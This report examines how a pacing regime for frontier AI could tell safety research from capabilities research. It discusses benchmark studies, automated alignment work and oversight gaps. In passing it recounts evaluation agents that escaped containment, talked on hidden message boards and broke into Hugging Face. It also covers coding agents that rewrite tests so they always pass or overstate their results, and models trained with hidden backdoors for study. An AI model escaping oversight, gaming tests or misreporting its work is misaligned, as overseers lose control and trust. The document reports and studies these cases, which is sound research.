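# Who should decide what counts as safety research when frontier AI development is slowed

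## What a pacing regime is and why it needs a rule about safety research

A pacing regime is any law, agreement or commitment that deliberately limits how fast the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems grow, without necessarily halting their development. People in the field call these systems frontier models, and call the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, developers. A pacing regime tries to slow capabilities research, which is work that makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. Most proposals exempt safety research, provisionally defined as work intended to reduce the harm AI systems may do, and some require more of it. Someone then has to decide which work counts as safety research, and a developer under a limit gains whenever its capabilities work is accepted as safety work.

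Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that AI runs on, and even the richest developer has a limited amount. Training uses compute to build a model by adjusting its internal numbers over weeks or months until it performs well. Inference uses compute to run the finished model, whether for customers or for the developer's own staff. In AI-automated research, a developer uses its existing models to write the code, run the experiments and increasingly pick the ideas for the next model. If the next model does the same for its successor, and so on, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

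How far AI research has been automated is partly disputed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, divides automated research into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. The length of software engineering tasks that models can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months, but there is less evidence on research taste. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. It is less clear whether partial automation already speeds up progress. IFP notes that in August 2026 the benchmarks of the research group Epoch AI showed no acceleration. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified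 tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI was a large part of the reason.

### Pacing and halting

Advocates of pacing stress that they do not want a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that training and technical progress would continue, with companies taking adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirming that they had. IFP goes further and says that paced automated research might still improve AI much faster than today, as long as the pacing ruled out the most extreme jumps.

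Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a halt. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellect and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. An inspector enforcing a total halt mostly needs to know whether large training runs are going on. Under pacing, laboratories keep operating, so the inspector has to tell safety research from other projects that may share a corridor, a codebase and some staff with it.

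### How pacing reached policy in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) counted 1,224 names a day later, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. A little under half of the signers worked at Anthropic. Nearly a tenth of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with about 3% of OpenAI's.

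The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that slowing alone would put any company or country at too great a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma because each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slow down. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

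Amodei drew on that incident and on the speed of automated research in his essay of 12 September. He proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, to check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This agreement would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and xAI's Elon Musk said they shared his concerns.

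Governments were less supportive. President Trump responded that "whoever wins AI, wins", and a day later wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). His adviser David Sacks told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The essay had also asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, which gave Beijing some reason to object. Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026) reports that European governments said halting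 AI was not an option, though Amodei had not proposed a halt. Some American legislators favoured the idea. In a September letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

On 29 September Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to make sure problems get fixed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution"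 crowns day of accelerating ambition*). None of the four measures limits the speed of development, so the accord is a safety agreement and not yet a pacing regime.

Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, came closer to a draft of one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out five principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives them in some detail:

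1. Developers would assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and not only when they release it.
2. Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would apply to recursive self-improvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work.
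5. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which the essay offers no figures.

Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted its own 14-day waiting period. Critics found the plan too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told reporters that the proposed waiting periods would still let progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams.

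### Where the classification question enters

The exception in the fourth principle matters because, in Amodei's case for slowing down, the benefit depends on how researchers spend the extra time. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that year were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, so nobody could say what to do with a pause. But he considers current models worth studying, and thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

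A toy calculation makes the point. Suppose that dangerous capabilities lie two years away at the present speed and adequate safeguards three. Halve the speed of all research, and the two arrive in four years and six: the safeguards still come too late. Halve the speed of capabilities research alone, and the safeguards arrive with a year to spare. An even slowdown would buy time for other things, such as public debate or repairs to vulnerable software, but it would do nothing for the order in which the two kinds of research finish. (The calculation assumes that the two can run at different speeds, which is itself open to doubt.)

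A regime can favour safety research in three ways. The most direct is a safety exemption, a clause that frees such research from a limit on other work. Amodei's fourth principle includes one in its waiting period of 60 to 90 days, when a team that wants to use the new model must show that its project is safety work. Much useful access depends on whether teams can show this.

A regime can also set a safety compute floor, the minimum share of a developer's computing power that must go to safety research. The developer doesn't need approval for each project, but it must report how it used its compute at the end of the period, and someone must decide which entries count as safety research. If the floor is 20% and the developer reports exactly that, but a quarter of the reported compute really went to capabilities work, the true share is 15%.

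The third way is to redirect resources. The think tank IFP, which finds the word "pacing" vague, bases its own definition on this approach and proposes a conditional rule. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, incentives would push its compute and talent out of those activities and into either spreading existing AI capabilities more widely, through inference and new applications, or research that makes further automation safer. That research would cover the safety of the models themselves and also "societal resilience", such as defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

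That is a broader idea of safety research than many alignment researchers would use, and it changes which cases are hard to classify. A project to find flaws in banking software before attackers do would count as resilience work, but a model that gets better at finding such flaws also gets better at exploiting them. The pressure to mislabel may be weaker than under an exemption, because a developer whose project fails to qualify as safety research might still honestly present it as a new application. And since the rule works by incentives, a mistake may reward the wrong project rather than allow a prohibited one. But whoever classifies projects must also distinguish applying a model from improving it. IFP leaves open which research activities a pacing rule should cover.

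Unlike all three, Amodei's fifth principle applies to a finished or planned model, and the test is whether safety has kept up with capability. A regulator could judge this without deciding whether a given experiment was safety research, although it would need some other way to measure safety.

### Four jobs for the decider

A working regime has to settle who does each of four jobs. The first is writing the definition of safety research. The second is applying it to cases, which is done by the classifying body. The third is hearing appeals from those who think the classifying body got a case wrong, and the fourth is punishing breaches.

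A developer under a 90-day waiting period might want to use its new model to search training data for examples that teach models to cheat on tests. Removing those examples should make later models more honest, and may also make them better at their tasks. A legislature or an agency could decide in public, for all developers at once, whether the definition of safety research covers projects with mixed purposes. But to establish whether this project has the purpose the developer claims, someone would have to read and understand confidential plans. That person must also be quick, because a ruling that takes 90 days has the same effect as a refusal. An appeal requires a second judge who took no part in the first decision. A private evaluator cannot impose a fine or order a project to stop unless a law or a contract gives it that power.

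The September accord left some of these roles unfilled. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the first job went to the parties that the standards would bind. External auditors got something like the second. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, and does not settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. Amodei's November plan divides the work among more parties, with an agency to set thresholds, licensed bodies to test, and regulators with the power to block. Even so, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) asks of the plan's first principle who would audit the risk reports, decide what must be in them, and judge whether they were good enough. An exemption for safety research would raise the same questions.

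### The two possible errors

A classifying body makes a false exemption when it accepts capabilities work as safety research, and a false refusal when it treats safety research as capabilities work.

A false exemption allows progress that the regime is meant to slow, and the harm can be out of proportion to the project's size. Under a compute floor, the loss is roughly the share of compute that the mislabelled work uses. Under a waiting period, one wrongly exempted project might find a cheaper way to train models, which the developer could then use in everything it does. Developers who read the exemption strictly also fall behind those who read it loosely, so the competition that made a common rule necessary gives all of them a reason to read it loosely. The public may also be reassured by a limit that has little effect. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research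 group, make a related complaint about Amodei's plan as a whole, which they fear could lead to "safety-washing", in which companies carry on dangerously with an official stamp of approval, Common Dreams reports.

Wrongly refusing a safety project loses safety research, and with it some of the reason for slowing down. Amodei estimates that pacing gains perhaps a year or two in total, so a project that waits three months for permission loses a noticeable part of that time. Researchers who expect a refusal will also choose safer-looking topics, and the projects they never propose won't appear in any record of decisions. These may include some of the best work on dangerous behaviour, which often needs the newest and most capable models. If the regime is voluntary, a developer that meets too many refusals can also leave.

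The right balance between false refusals and false exemptions depends on which danger seems greater. Someone who expects automated research to run out of control within months will accept many false refusals to prevent one false exemption, while someone who thinks the main danger is a shortage of good alignment research will accept more false exemptions to avoid false refusals. Whatever balance is chosen, if only applicants can appeal, the working definition of safety research will widen over the years, because appeals will correct false refusals and leave false exemptions in place. A developer that receives a false refusal knows it and has every reason to appeal, but one that receives a false exemption has no reason to mention it, and its rivals and the public will usually not know that the project exists.

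## Why safety research and capabilities research overlap

In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of draft rules from August 2026, AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to tell safety research from capabilities research. Developers know much more about their own projects than a regulator does, and the distinction itself is ambiguous because most research will probably be a mixture of the two. An inspector with full access to a developer's files could make up the gap in knowledge, but the ambiguity would remain.

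The claim about mixtures is a forecast, and the group gives no count of projects to support it. Modellers also assume their figures for capability spillover, the gain in capabilities from safety work. AI Futures Project assumes that safety research on 25% of a developer's compute advances capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a mathematical model of compute rules, sets its spillover parameter at 0.2. The true figure surely varies a lot between kinds of research, partly because safety work can raise capabilities in several ways.

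### How safety work raises capabilities

A single result can improve both safety and capabilities. For example, a training method that stops a model from making up facts removes a hazard and also makes the model more accurate. The developer gets the capability gain by doing the research, so no rule about what happens afterwards can take it away.

In other cases the result matters only for safety, but the tools used to produce it would work equally well for other research. One team might build software to run hundreds of experiments on why models lie, and another team could then use it for experiments on mathematics. The capability gain requires this second project, which a pacing regime could in principle cover even if it exempted the first.

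Safer models are also more useful and sell better. A company will hesitate to let an AI agent read its email if a hidden instruction in an incoming message can take the agent over. Fixing this lets the developer sell the agent for more jobs and spend the revenue on compute, even though the fix doesn't make the model smarter. It would be odd for a regime to count this against a project, since commercial reward is one of the few incentives developers have to do safety work voluntarily. But because developers can profit from safety work, a developer's claim to have made its product safer is weak evidence that it has given anything up.

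### Measuring the overlap with benchmarks

Developers often support safety claims with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far such scores merely reflect general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress, whether deliberately or by mistake.

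The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered areas such as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They then reduced the 12 scores to one by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. This single number captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and compared that ranking with the ranking by capability. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, and the researchers counted anything below 0.4 as low.

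| What the safety benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of long passages (used in oversight research) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Quality of conversation | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Graduate-level science questions (used in oversight research) | GPQA | 0.78 |
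| Which chatbot people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Refusing harmful requests despite tricks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks followed general capability closely, so a developer could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model. The weapons knowledge benchmark has a large negative correlation with capability because it is a knowledge test scored in reverse. Since better models do worse on it, nobody can pass off a general improvement as safety progress on this benchmark.

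Small choices of method changed the correlations. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with plain accuracy, because it also rewards being right. Another, which isolates the calibration error, had a correlation of 0.20. Ren and colleagues also found that the usual verbal arguments for and against treating each field as distinct from capabilities work predicted the correlations badly. Much the same arguments apply to all research on adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to make a model fail. Yet an older test with deliberately tricky sentences had a correlation above 0.8 with capability, while three tests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals, had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. If specialists can't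 predict these correlations by reasoning, a classifying body shouldn't expect to predict them from the project description in an application.

The study is only indirect evidence about spillover, though. It compares finished models and shows that more capable ones tend to score better on certain safety tests, whereas spillover means that safety research improves capability. A team could raise a model's TruthfulQA score by teaching it more facts or by teaching it to admit ignorance, and the correlation would be 0.81 in either case. A low correlation doesn't rule out spillover either, since a method invented to reduce sycophancy might turn out to improve training in general. Because transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) had no well-established benchmarks, the study leaves them out, and with them most of interpretability and a good part of monitoring.

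Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran a similar analysis for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. They used a knowledge score made from two exams, one of which was GPQA. (GPQA was meant to make realistic oversight experiments possible, so it has served as both a safety benchmark and a measure of capability.) Across 20 models, the knowledge score had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks. Its relation to safety was much less clear. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour. When the researchers added newer models, for a total of 40, this correlation shrank to −0.16. The correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. The researchers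 could not rule out chance as the cause of either change. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared among 18. These correlations can evidently change a lot depending on which models are tested, which is a reason to be careful with the 2024 figures too, as they came from 26 models that are now old.

A better design holds the model fixed and changes only the research method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and cheating on tasks. The best methods reduced all ten, including on benchmarks the agents had never seen, while largely preserving general capability. But the capability check rejected a method only if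 the model became clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, so a method that improved all three would have passed. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be made safer without a large loss in the skills tested. It doesn't show how much capability the safety work might have added.

### Research that trains and supervises models

The overlap is probably largest in training from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer then trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. This can teach a model to refuse when someone asks how to make a nerve agent. But people also prefer answers that are correct, complete and easy to follow, so the same training makes the model a better assistant. The two benchmarks of human preference in the table, MT-Bench and Chatbot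 Arena, are about as closely tied to capability as the capability benchmarks are to each other. Training on refusals alone overlaps less with capabilities research, because it makes the model willing to do less.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out AI research, shows how one project can contain both safety and capabilities research. It includes a benchmark on which current agents fail to locate cheating well enough, and two training methods. One method uses simulated people to teach agents to work better with humans, and the other uses experts' standards to improve the agents' writing. The paper presents all of this work as a path to research agents that are "more capable and aligned". A classifying body could fairly easily accept the cheating benchmark as safety research. The training methods are harder to classify, because an agent that works well with human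 researchers is easier to oversee and also gets more research done.

Scalable oversight, the use of models to oversee other models, addresses the problem that people can't reliably check work that is beyond them. One approach is to study whether a weak model can supervise the training of a strong one, as a stand-in for people supervising a model smarter than they are. If it works, developers can correct very capable systems and also train them better, because developers run short of good feedback once their models outperform the people who grade them. The critics whom Ren and colleagues cite call this field late-stage capabilities research.

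Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set AI agents to work on this problem. They measured the share of the performance gap that a method closes, where 0 means the strong student does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The tests covered people's preferences between chatbot answers, checking mathematics and checking code. A developer would like to improve all three for commercial reasons, so the potential overlap with capabilities research was nearly complete. In practice, though, almost no benefit seems to have carried over. When the team tried one of the best ideas on the production model Claude Sonnet 4.0, using real data about helpfulness, the score rose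 by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they had not drawn out enough of what the model knew, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they were developed on.

The experiment is also an example of a newer kind of work, in which AI systems do alignment research. Anthropic considers this automation increasingly important if safety research is to keep pace with AI that helps to build itself. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee expressing his own views, goes further and thinks the key goal of restraining capabilities is to make room for alignment research, including automated research. He acknowledges that someone frightened enough of capability breakthroughs from such research could reasonably want to forbid it along with everything else.

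Although the results here may be quite specific to safety, the tools also apply to capabilities research. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, five agents received a literature survey. Each then proposed a method, used it to train a model for about half an hour on one chip, sent the model to a separate evaluator for scoring, and posted the outcome on a forum where the others could build on it. The same setup would work for capabilities research if mathematics tests replaced the deception tests. It might even work better, since the researchers worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. IFP cites the weak-to-strong result, a success for alignment research, as a sign that frontier models are acquiring the "research taste" that full automation of AI research would require.

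In a further test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is safety research by any ordinary definition, but it also involves one AI system training a more capable one, which is what a limit on recursive self-improvement is meant to slow.

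### Research that inspects and tests models

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings rather than its outputs. It might one day show that a model is lying when its answers look fine. It can also show a developer which parts of a training process work. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), a mathematical proposal for funding alignment, states that capability and alignment are "not canonically distinguishable" and gives interpretability as its example.

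Wen and colleagues provide a small example. One of their agents' best methods, which closed 93% of the gap, trained a probe on the strong model's internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a particular kind of information, in this case a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. The method then gave more weight to training examples on which the probe agreed with the weak teacher. A technique that could help catch a dishonest model was therefore used to train a better one. This single case, on small models, shows that interpretability tools can also improve capabilities, but not how often they do. For interpretability as a whole, the overlap could be anywhere from slight to considerable, and there is much less evidence than there is for human feedback.

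Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a pacing regime with capability thresholds couldn't work without them. Running an evaluation doesn't improve the model, but a developer can use the same hard, automatically graded tasks to train a model by trial and error, and Ren and colleagues point out that any popular benchmark becomes a competition to raise the score. To find the most a model can do, evaluators also have to learn how to get its best performance, with good tools, long thinking time and no refusals, and that knowledge can be used to make the model more useful. The overlap is mainly in the tasks and the know-how, and its size depends on whether the developer keeps them away from its training teams.

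Some researchers train models to be misaligned, for example by giving a model a hidden goal or making it sabotage code when it sees a certain phrase. They then check whether their methods can find or remove the fault, which they can only do if they know for certain that it is there. The contribution to capabilities looks small, because there is little demand for misaligned models and small models are often enough for the research. Any spillover would come from learning how to make a trained behaviour persist. These projects sound alarming when described, so there is a high risk that reviewers will wrongly refuse them. But the danger is real if someone does this with a very capable model and lets it out, so a project can be almost entirely safety research and still be among the most hazardous a lab runs.

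### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest example of dangerous safety work is OpenAI's accident of July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that it happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which the company ran to find out what its models could do and which safeguards they would need. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the accident.

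The trouble started earlier, in training. In May and June, agents that were supposed to work in isolation found that they could leave each other notes on an internal server for software packages. They also found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with the server when it broke down on 4 July didn't learn why it mattered. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the notes, and the evaluations resumed.

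By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and many were stuck. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed there. Some agents looked for solutions elsewhere. On 10 July one found login details for Hugging Face that users had accidentally exposed, and the next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on the company's servers. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. The law firm Holland & Knight puts the total at about 1,200 escaped agents and more than 70,000 messages. Most of the agents already had the string of text they needed. They carried on because they had read in a public description of the test that the grader would also check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

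A pacing regime that exempted all evaluations would have exempted this evaluation. Its safety purpose was genuine, and any sensible classifying body would have accepted it as safety research. Yet part of the danger came from that purpose. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting high-risk hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Leaving the filters on would have prevented the test from measuring this.

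But OpenAI also left out precautions that would not have spoiled the measurement. It already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, and used them on many training runs, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. When the company later applied its current monitors to the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. With this kind of monitoring, the evaluation could have been much safer and still informative.

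This suggests that an exemption for safety research should lift only the limit on speed. Whether a project is safety research is a separate question from whether it is safe to carry out. Under a new internal rule, OpenAI requires chain-of-thought monitoring for every training run and evaluation in which a model of a certain capability uses tools, whatever the work is for. The history of the incident is also evidence that evaluations alone were not to blame. OpenAI found that forbidden communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, so the evaluation exposed behavior that ordinary capabilities research had helped to produce.

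### Monitoring and information security

Most of what OpenAI did afterwards falls into two kinds of work that overlap less with capabilities research. One is monitoring, which means watching what models do, and where possible what they think, to catch bad behaviour early. Monitoring uses compute that could have gone to training, and its direct gain in capability is slight, but it also improves capability indirectly. When a monitor catches agents cheating, the developer also learns which training tasks reward cheating. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that look at how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. Agents trained this way should be more honest and more dependable at long jobs. Good monitoring also lets a developer leave its agents to work alone for longer, which speeds up any research they are doing.

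Information security protects models and research from theft and keeps models inside the systems meant to contain them. It often slows the developer down. OpenAI imposed strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" and reported significant costs and delays to its frontier research. Security can also slow the whole field by preventing rivals from stealing and copying a developer's work. AI Futures Project has this benefit in mind when it worries about Chinese companies stealing American algorithms. Work that makes models better at finding security flaws is an exception, because attackers can use the same skill. OpenAI uses its own models to test its defences in this way. A developer might list both a firewall and a training run for automated hackers under "security" in its accounts, but only the firewall is clearly safety work.

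OpenAI's response also shows a link between safety and capabilities that isn't really spillover. The company put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models were aligned. Under such a policy, every successful alignment project brings the next capability gain closer. A pacing regime is supposed to let development go ahead when the safeguards are ready, so this link is a poor reason to classify all alignment research as capabilities research. By that standard, any research that helped make a model safe enough to use would count as capabilities research.

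### Where the distinction holds

Much research is clearly either capabilities or safety work. Writing faster code for AI chips, finding a cheaper model design and collecting more data for a larger training run are all capabilities research, and almost the only safety argument for them is that researchers need strong models to study. Protecting a model's weights from theft and removing its knowledge of how to make pathogens are safety work.

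*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a difference that remains even when the methods look alike. Mainstream AI research has to show what a system can do, while alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do. A 99.9% success rate is an excellent result for a capabilities team, but a safety team has to focus on the remaining 0.1%, because an attacker, or the model itself, may seek out exactly those cases. This distinction doesn't settle every case, since much alignment work, including that of Chen and colleagues, consists of raising average scores. Still, a team that can't name the failure it is trying to rule out probably isn't doing safety research.

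There is also some evidence that a model's safety depends on more than its capability. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores behaved quite differently depending on who had made them. After controlling for knowledge, the developer was associated with about a third of the remaining variation in one safety measure and more than half in the other. The comparison covers only seven developers and can't establish a cause, but it is consistent with the idea that some companies put more effort into safety than others and that this effort makes their models safer.

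How far AI Futures Project is right depends on what counts as a mixture. If any spillover is enough, nearly every project in these families qualifies, even a firewall, because it lets a company run its experiments with less worry. If the capability gain has to be on the same scale as the safety gain, the mixtures include human feedback, much of oversight research, the tools for automated research, some evaluations and perhaps some interpretability. They don't include most monitoring or information security, or the study of deliberately misaligned models. Under this stricter definition, mixtures may well be a minority of projects, but they could still account for most of the compute, because the families with the most overlap are the ones that train models, which takes a lot of compute.

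## Tests that could separate safety research from capabilities research

A classifying body needs a test to rule on work that serves both safety and capabilities. A test is a stated condition that work must meet to count as safety research. Tests come in five basic kinds, though real rules often combine them.

| Test | Work counts as safety research if |
|---|---|
| Purpose | its main aim is to reduce the harm AI systems may do |
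| Subject | its topic is on a list of exempt topics |
| Effect | it raises capabilities by no more than a set amount |
| Differential effect | it helps safety more than it helps capabilities |
| Use | its results stay out of products and out of the developer's next model |

The aim of a pacing regime is to delay dangerous capabilities without delaying the safeguards against them, and each of these conditions is only a proxy, or stand-in, for that aim. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a legal article about rules for new technologies, illustrates the problem with the philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. If the rule exists to spare visitors diesel fumes, it is overinclusive, because it also bans vehicles that emit none. If it exists to keep out loud music, it is underinclusive, because people can carry speakers in by hand. In a pacing regime, an overinclusive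 limit causes false refusals and an underinclusive one causes false exemptions. The article still defends many proxies. A speed limit of 55 forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an order to drive safely.

### A coding agent that fakes its tests

Coding agents write software, test it and report the result. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. If the score comes from automatic tests, an agent can earn it by tampering with the tests, which is a form of reward hacking. Agents also mislead their users about their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) draws on cases where a user challenged an agent's report and the agent admitted the mistake. Of 339 false or unsupported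 claims, 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone. One agent reported that it had repaired a database setup, but its code discarded every database command.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let small models rewrite the tests for a set of programming problems, without suggesting that they do so. One model, Phi-4-mini, rewrote the tests right away, but its own code failed the new ones. It then tried to solve the problems honestly, which rarely worked, and finally replaced the tests with print commands that always counted as a pass. By the end of training, it cheated 99.9% of the time.

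The researchers' remedy measures how strongly the model's internal activity resembles a pattern associated with taking shortcuts, and reduces the reward for attempts in which the pattern is strong. Cheating fell to 24.9%, and the share of problems the model solved without access to the tests rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. In a larger model, Qwen3-8B, cheating fell from 75.2% to 16.0% and the share of solved problems rose from 14.0% to 24.5%. The method made both models more honest and more useful. A developer might want an exemption to work on a method like this for its own coding agents.

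### Purpose

A purpose test classifies research by what the team is trying to achieve. The evidence is in the proposal, the budget, the team's messages and the results its managers will judge it by. A classifying body can rule before the work starts and check later whether the project kept to its plan. Anthropic uses this kind of test for its own 14-day waiting period.

Wu and Tang's project would pass a test based on researchers' motives, because they worry that reward hacking can grow into deception and other misbehaviour. But a product team could run the same experiment, with the same measures of cheating and problem solving, and fail the test because its motive was that customers dislike agents that fake results.

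The design of an experiment sometimes suggests whether it is safety research. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a coding agent's internal activity and is trained to flag attempts to cheat, even when they fail. A failed attempt usually earns no reward, so a team that cared only about performance would have less reason to look for it. When the researchers used the monitor to penalise cheating during training, the share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the agent could still produce honest, correct solutions.

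The simplest way to game the test is to write a different proposal. Developers can also exploit the mix of motives behind most projects. A rule that required safety to be the only motive would exclude most of what companies do, while a rule that accepted safety as one motive among several would admit nearly everything. A "main aim" rule falls between these, but the classifying body would have to rank motives that the team may never have ranked itself. It would be easier to investigate a stricter version, under which work qualifies only if the developer would not have paid for it without the safety reason. The developer would probably have paid for the coding method anyway, so the method would fail.

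### Subject

A list of exempt topics is the most clear-cut of the five tests. Anyone who knows the field can compare a project with the list in an afternoon, and developers can predict before they apply whether their project will be exempt.

The coding method passes if the list names reward hacking, and fails if the list goes by technique and leaves out reinforcement learning. A list of techniques is also inadequate when only the purpose separates a forbidden use of a technique from a recommended one. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, would have a developer stop all training of a model, including fine-tuning and training from human feedback, if the model turns out to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It also suggests using those same two techniques during the pause to make the model safer.

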